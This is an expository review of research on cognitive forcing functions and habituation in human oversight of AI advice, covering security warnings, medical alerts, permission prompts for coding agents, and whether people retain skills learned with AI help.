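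Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, worked out what researchers would need to measure. They wrote about trials that compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, so applying their method to forcing functions is an extension. At any given time,

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is a design's effect on people who use it for the first time at a given point. The habituation effect is the difference at that point between people who have used the design all along and those first-time users.

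Suppose all the clerks at a company use AI advice, and some must also answer a question about each recommendation. In week 12, the company measures what share of the wrong advice each group rejects.

| Clerks | Wrong advice rejected in week 12 |
|---|---|
| **Never had the question** | 40% |
| **Got the question for the first time in week 12** | 50% |
| **Had the question since week 1** | 43% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points and the habituation effect is a loss of 7, which leaves a total gain of 3. The question works well on people who are new to it, so the company may only need to show it less often. Without the middle group, the company would see only the 3-point gain and might replace the question, thinking it had never done much.

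Comparing the same clerks in week 1 and week 12 wouldn't isolate the effect of repeated exposure, because the claims may also get harder or the clerks may gain experience. If the immediate effect had been 12 points in week 1, the total effect would have fallen by 9 points by week 12, but only 7 of those points would come from repeated exposure.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered trial to get all three groups. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the design throughout and some never to have it. Others start at different times, so that every period has first-time users, and others stop at different times, so that researchers can measure any effect that remains after the design is removed. In a trial of forcing, everyone should use the AI from the beginning. Otherwise, a clerk who starts in week 12 would be new to both the question and the AI.

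A simpler trial would switch the design on for a random half of each person's cases, but people would then get only half the exposure. In Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long trial of this kind captures only half the change that constant exposure would cause. Experiments that mix several forcing designs within one session may have the same weakness.

The staggered trial needs many more people, however. In one simulation, long exposure made people agree with the AI more often. When the increase was 20 percentage points, the staggered trial estimated the total effect more accurately than the simpler trial only if it had at least about 175 people. When the increase was 5 points, the staggered trial needed about 3,700.

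### Few long studies of forcing

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or carried over after the assistance ended, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. Half of the trials with available figures asked each person to make 28 decisions or fewer.

Very few published experiments seem to have tested cognitive forcing functions with AI advice over more than one session. People in the 2021 meal experiment answered 13 questions with each interface, and sessions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lasted about an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that most evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single decisions rather than longer conversations, and their own participants had only two conversations.

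The gains from cognitive forcing functions may plausibly shrink with repeated use, but hardly anyone has tested this. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that long studies are hard to run because researchers have to keep participants from dropping out and keep the software working. It also explains why a single session can mislead. Early enthusiasm for a new tool can fade, but people also learn how the tool works, adapt it to their own purposes or stop using it. The longer-term evidence comes from studies of other kinds of prompt.

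### Security warnings

Psychologists use "habituation" more narrowly than Wang and Baiocchi do, to mean a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to study habituation to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. People's attention to the warnings partly recovered from one day to the next, but still declined over the week.

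In a second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less. The decline was slower for participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

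Habituation can also start very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. An experiment that tests a forcing function on a dozen cases may therefore already include some of the decline, so its result may overstate the lasting benefit less than expected.

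Two older experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues describe, are closer to the clerk's problem. After people had seen the same message many times in quick succession, the researchers changed its content. Only 14% of people noticed immediately. In the later experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. A clerk who sees the same box on every claim could similarly miss the one time it contains an important question.

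People may get used to questions more slowly than to warnings, because a warning usually repeats the same text, while a question about an insurance claim changes with the claim. Even people who are used to seeing the question box may still have to read the question to answer it. Habituation would probably be fastest for a plain "Are you sure?".

### Overridden medical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. Doctors who get many alerts may start to dismiss even the important ones. This is called alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi treat it as a form of underreliance, and cite research on doctors who override drug alerts and on the effects of workload and repeated alerts.

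In one model of alert fatigue, people follow an algorithm less each time they see it make a mistake. When it errs on 20% of cases, their agreement with it eventually falls twice as far as when it errs on 10%. This differs from habituation to a security warning, which repetition alone can cause. Changing an alert's colour, a remedy for habituation, won't help if the alert is usually wrong.

Doctors who override most alerts may still be paying attention. If 90 of 100 alerts are false alarms, a doctor who overrides 90 may have judged every one correctly. Researchers have to know which alerts were right before they can tell fatigue from good judgement.

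### Eighteen months of required justifications

The best evidence that a forcing function can keep working comes from a trial that didn't involve AI. Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as flu and acute bronchitis. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, they randomly assigned each practice up to three measures.

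One measure required clinicians to write a reason when they prescribed an antibiotic. *How effective are social norms interventions*, a review, describes the prompt used in a smaller pilot. The prompt contained a summary of the guidelines and a notice that colleagues could read the reason in the patient's record. If clinicians left the box empty, the record would state that they had given no justification.

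In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices that required justifications, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. After adjustment for other differences, requiring justifications reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The requirement was therefore still having an effect after a year and a half.

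Because the control practices also saw a large fall, a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The same was true in the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, where the rate for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% but none of the three measures had a significant effect on it.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports what researchers found when they followed the practices for a year after the measures ended.

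| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| **Required justification** | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| **Suggested alternatives to antibiotics** | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| **Emails comparing clinicians with the best performers** | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Only the emails still had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when prompts disappeared from their software, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

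The trial is weaker evidence that cognitive forcing keeps working with AI advice than its length suggests. Clinicians could avoid writing a reason by not prescribing, which was nearly always the right choice, so the prompt pushed them towards it. This push doesn't depend on the prompt being new, because typing a reason is as much trouble the hundredth time as the first, and colleagues can still read it. A clerk who has to give a reason whether she accepts or rejects the AI's advice isn't pushed towards either choice, so the benefit depends on her continuing to think.

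The prompts were also rare, and a clerk might see as many in half an hour as a clinician in the trial saw in a month. The trial recorded 16,959 visits for these illnesses during the 18 months, or about four per clinician per month, and the prompt appeared only if the clinician chose an antibiotic.

### Approving what coding agents do

People who use AI coding agents see prompts far more often. These agents write software and run commands on a person's computer, and many ask for permission first. A permission prompt is a forcing function because the agent can't continue until the user responds, but it is a very weak one because the user only has to click.

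Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure measures how carefully users check the commands, because most commands are probably safe and deserve approval.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

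This fits the idea that people get used to prompts, but other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized where the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and they may also have been tired. Testers also had less reason to be careful than they would at work, since none of their own files were at risk.

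Even early in a session, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. So most of the problem was there before they had much time to get used to the session's requests, although they may have brought the habit from their own work. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often than requests to run commands, which may explain some of the difference, but they may also contain more to object to.

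In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over a period of months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient overall.

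Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the increase in approvals and decrease in comments, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is weak because better code could produce the same pattern by giving reviewers fewer mistakes to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality.

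### Habituation, fatigue, workarounds and trust

A fall in checking can have several causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Habituation** | People pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times | Attention returns when the prompt looks different or has been absent for a while |
| **Fatigue** | People are too tired to check carefully | A break helps, and people also do worse on unfamiliar prompts when tired |
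| **Learned workaround** | People find a way to satisfy or avoid the prompt without thinking | Stock answers, or settings that turn the prompt off |
| **Justified trust** | People check less because the AI has proved reliable | Checking returns when people learn that the AI has become less accurate |

Workarounds are the easiest to observe. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

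People who turned the prompts off may have read every one carefully until then. An analyst who looked only at the remaining prompts would miss these people. Nobody in the clerk's office can turn the box off, so she gets around it by pasting in the same sentence every time.

Prompts can also lose their effect because refusing seems pointless to users. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals make permission decisions, one participant described refusing several requests only for the agent to try another approach. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

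Of the reasons people might check less over time, justified trust is the hardest to distinguish from habituation. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they will sensibly check less as they learn that an AI system is reliable. They will then miss more mistakes, as they would through habituation, so counting how many planted mistakes they catch isn't enough to separate the two explanations. A better test would be to tell people that the system has started to make more errors, or to make the consequences of a mistake more serious. People who had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort should start checking again, while people who clicked from habit might carry on as before.

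Experienced users of coding agents seem to adjust how they supervise. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which isn't simply paying less attention. The data don't show whether they caught more mistakes that way.

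### Changing the prompts

Designers can slow habituation by varying a prompt. Vance and colleagues used the four changes, out of 12, that had held attention best in earlier brain scans. They added a symbol, turned the background red, made the warning jiggle, or made it grow as it appeared. They also describe an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which the buttons on a warning changed places at random. In risky situations, people ignored these warnings less often than ordinary ones.

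Changing only the appearance of a forcing function may not be enough. A red box could make the clerk notice the question again, but she can still paste in her usual answer. Varying the question itself would make that harder, because she would have to read it each time. On one claim she might have to say what the AI assumed about the leak, and on another, which policy exclusion it relied on.

Varying the prompts doesn't help with the other causes. A tired clerk needs a break, and one who rightly trusts a very accurate system may find the changes annoying. Showing prompts less often could help with both habituation and fatigue, which fits Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that arguments against the AI's answer helped less when people saw them every time.

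People may also get used to warnings whose appearance keeps changing. Vance and colleagues' field experiment lasted three weeks, so it can't show whether a warning that jiggles one day and turns red the next still gets attention after a year.

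## Learning that remains after the AI is removed

An insurance clerk who stops reading a question after a few weeks may still have learned from it. If answering it taught her which leaks the policy excludes, she could judge later claims better without the question, or even without the AI. A forcing function might be worthwhile, then, even if it doesn't improve today's decisions.

Good decisions with AI don't show that someone is learning. A clerk who copies a system that is right on 90% of claims will be right 90% of the time on her first day and a year later, even if she learns nothing. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments AI help has repeatedly improved performance without improving learning.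 In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) describes two programmers who produce the same work with AI, although one uses it to support practice and the other uses it instead of practising.

### How researchers test for learning

A test of learning has three stages. People first work on some cases alone, which shows what they already know, then on others with the AI, and finally alone on new cases that depend on the same knowledge. The final cases have to be new because someone who sees the same case twice may simply remember the answer. Researchers also need a comparison group that practises without AI, since people can improve from practice itself. Ideally, the last stage comes days or weeks later, when people have had time to forget.

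Researchers also have to keep participants from using AI when they shouldn't. In the first pilot for Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to program without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings cut this only to 25%, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

### Having to draw the conclusion

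In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from AI advice while making decisions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates). Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. For each fact, participants answered a question before getting help, another with help and a third afterwards, each about different meals.

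The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

Learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

Someone who goes from 60% to 80% has a learning score of 0.5, because the formula divides the 20-point gain by the 40 points they could have gained. If their percentage falls, the formula divides the change by the starting percentage instead.

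Each of three experiments compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback that didn't involve AI. With simple feedback, people learned only whether their answer was right. With full feedback, they also read the relevant fact.

| Kind of AI help | People | Improvement while the AI helped | Learning from AI help | Learning from simple feedback | Learning from full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
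| **Recommendation and explanation** | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| **Own answer first, then both** | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| **Explanation only** | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation led them to learn significantly more than they did from simple feedback. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same result.

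Having to draw the conclusion themselves probably made people use the explanation. Someone who reads that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal contains milk, and so connects the fact with the food. If the AI also names the right meal, they can choose it without reading about milk. The researchers based this design partly on studies of navigation. In one, by Dey and colleagues, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got arrows for each turn, and learned more about the route.

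The second design's failure is more surprising because answering first was one of the forcing functions in the 2021 meal experiment. People with full feedback also answered first and then read the same kind of fact, yet they learned. One difference is that full feedback told them definitely whether they were wrong, whereas the AI offered a recommendation that might be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected this recommendation without thinking about the explanation. They also suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know. If so, a forcing function can help people resist wrong advice without teaching them anything new.

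The three designs were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the comparisons with feedback. On-screen arrows also pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other designs, which may have affected what people read. The AI never made a mistake, although the instructions warned that it could. A real system could teach people a false fact, and reasoning from that fact might make them remember it better.

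### Explanations that address a likely mistake

AI advice can also teach people while still including a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a team led by Buçinca kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. The AI recommended pilates for one of them, Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

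An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for Natalie, including its intensity and that people can do it indoors. A contrastive explanation compares pilates with another option. The participant reads that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility. A participant who was about to choose resistance training learns what they overlooked.

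To predict the likely mistake, the researchers gave each exercise a score:

Score = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ + …

Each *m* measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and each weight *w* is how important that respect is. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise expert's choices and another from ordinary people's choices. When the AI was right, it recommended the exercise that scored highest under the expert's weights. The predicted mistake was whichever of the other exercises scored highest under ordinary people's weights. The software then compared the two exercises term by term, using the expert's weights, and a language model described the terms that differed.

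In the experiment, 628 participants each chose exercises for five people on their own, then for 14 with help from a simulated AI, and then for five more on their own. The AI was right 71% of the time.

| Kind of help | Accuracy with help | Overreliance | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 31% | – | 32% |
| **Ordinary explanation** | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| **Contrast with the predicted mistake** | 56% | 58% | 47% |
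| **Own answer first, then contrast with that answer** | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw explanations that drew a contrast with the predicted mistake scored significantly higher on a final test without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The two groups had similar accuracy and overreliance while they had the AI, so an experiment without a final test would have found no benefit.

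It is less clear whether the explanation has to address the right mistake. Another group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and got 41% right afterwards, but the difference between 41% and 47% could be due to chance.

People can ignore a contrastive explanation, so it is not a forcing function. Making people answer before they saw the contrast produced no detectable improvement in learning over ordinary explanations. It also made them feel less competent and less free to choose than showing the same kind of contrast before they decided. Answering first did not reduce overreliance in this experiment either, perhaps because the AI's explanations directly countered each person's choice and persuaded them to abandon it.

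### Step-by-step questions about code

Forcing may teach more if people have to reason through each part of a solution. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways to make programming students engage with code from an AI. In the step-by-step design, the AI hid its code and asked what the program should do next. After the student answered, it showed the next line with an explanation, then asked about the one after that. Other designs had students put scrambled lines in order, predict a variable's value, find planted errors, or retype the code.

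In the first study, 82 students used either one of these designs or an ordinary display of code and explanation. They then wrote two similar programs without AI. Students who had used the step-by-step design averaged 58, compared with 32 for those who had used the ordinary display. With only 10 or 11 students in each group, even this large difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then improved the step-by-step and prediction designs and tested them on 42 more students, each of whom used both designs and the ordinary display. After a 15-minute break, the students filled in missing lines of code without AI.

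| Design | Time spent, compared with the ordinary display | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary display** | – | 58 |
| **Step by step** | 1.8 times as long | 55 |
| **Predicting values and explaining the code** | 2.7 times as long | 64 |

None of the score differences was significant, and the step-by-step design's advantage had disappeared. The second test may have missed a benefit because students completed programs instead of writing whole ones, which required less original work. But together, the studies don't show that any of the designs improved students' programming.

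Kazemitabaar and colleagues still recommend the step-by-step design, mainly because it seemed to give students a better sense of their own ability. After using each design, students rated their confidence that they could write similar code alone. The correlation between confidence and score was 0.26 with the step-by-step design, 0.16 with the ordinary display and 0.15 with the prediction design. All three correlations are weak. Only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't show a real difference between the designs.

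A correlation also can't show whether students were overconfident. If every student expected to score 30 points more than they did, confidence and score would be perfectly correlated even though every student was overconfident. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing each student's expected and actual scores.

### A plain tutor and a guarded one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, on learning with a chatbot in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students received different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers, in which every problem resembled one of the practice problems.

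The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain tutor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table is calculated from figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

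| | Books and notes | Plain tutor | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice score** | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| **Exam score** | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain tutor raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. Bastani and colleagues think exam scores fell mainly because students copied answers instead of working them out, rather than because the tutor's mistakes taught them faulty methods. The tutor was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it students' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems when the tutor had tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. A better model would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't stop students from copying, and they might copy from it even more readily.

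The guarded tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it didn't improve exam scores. It both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and notes, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to its advantage over the plain tutor.

Students misjudged how both tutors affected them. Those with the plain tutor didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better than they had. A school that relied on students' opinions would have missed the plain tutor's harm and believed the guarded tutor had a benefit that it didn't have.

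### Programmers learning a new tool

Skilled adults can also learn less when they use AI for something new. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete code. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group got about half the points, roughly four fewer than the other group, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and having to fix them probably taught them this skill. People need the same skill to check an AI's code, so learning with AI could make later overreliance harder to prevent.

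The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly everyone by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then had it write the code** | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
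| **Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it** | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Programmers who asked for explanations did much better than those who handed the work to the assistant, and took only slightly longer than the fastest group. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more skilled to begin with. The result is therefore only weak evidence for an assistant that makes people ask about the code before they can use it.

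### How long the gains lasted

None of these experiments tested people on a later day. Gajos and Mamykina's participants typically finished the whole experiment, including the final questions, in about six minutes. The Turkish students took each exam in the same session as their practice, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the programming tasks. Even the 15-minute break in the second study of code designs is short, since a worker might need a skill for months.

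Testing immediately could overstate the benefit, because people may soon forget what they learned, such as a fact about avocados, or understate it, if effortful practice helps them remember for longer. The staggered trials proposed for studying repeated exposure could help, since they include people who stop using a design partway through.

A few longer studies suggest how ordinary assistance can affect people's skills. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which 69 high-school students learned Python over seven sessions and then had two sessions without AI. Students who already had a better grasp of the concepts learned more if they had AI. But students who had let the AI solve tasks for them later did worse without it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* cites a case in which accountants had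 used software to manage fixed assets for years, and their loss of skill became apparent only when their company stopped using it.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The users who qualified for major in-person contests held without AI seem to have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. This fits the experiments, but the programmers chose how to use AI, so differences in talent or motivation could explain part of the pattern.

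### When later skill could justify forcing

Suppose a new clerk must answer a two-minute question on each of her first 200 claims. The questions take 400 minutes and don't improve her decisions at the time. Suppose they do teach her enough to get 8 percentage points more claims right when she works alone, about the size of the benefit from contrastive explanations. If a mistake takes an hour to correct, she saves on average 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on each later claim she settles alone. She recovers the 400 minutes after about 84 such claims, or three days' work at 30 claims a day.

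If she always has the AI, her new knowledge matters mainly when the AI is wrong. Suppose that happens on 5% of claims, and she becomes 8 percentage points more likely to get those right without rejecting any more good advice. She then saves only 0.05 × 0.08 × 60 = 0.24 minutes per claim, and would need about 1,700 claims to recover the time she spent on the questions. That would take nearly three months, and she would have to remember what she had learned throughout.

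Learning therefore justifies forcing more for trainees, or for people who will sometimes work without AI, than for experienced staff who always have it. A company could also limit the questions to the first few weeks, before they become routine and while a clerk has the most to learn.

But the calculation holds only if forcing teaches people something, and the designs tested so far often haven't. Having people answer first didn't clearly teach them more than ordinary explanations did in the exercise experiment, or more than simple feedback did in the food experiments. Buçinca and colleagues also found that learning was harder to improve than accuracy when software chose which kind of help to give. The most promising forcing design is to give an explanation without a recommendation, which taught people facts about food without making their choices worse at the time. For the clerk, this would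 mean showing her the policy's rule on gradual leaks and letting her decide whether it applies to the kitchen in the photographs.
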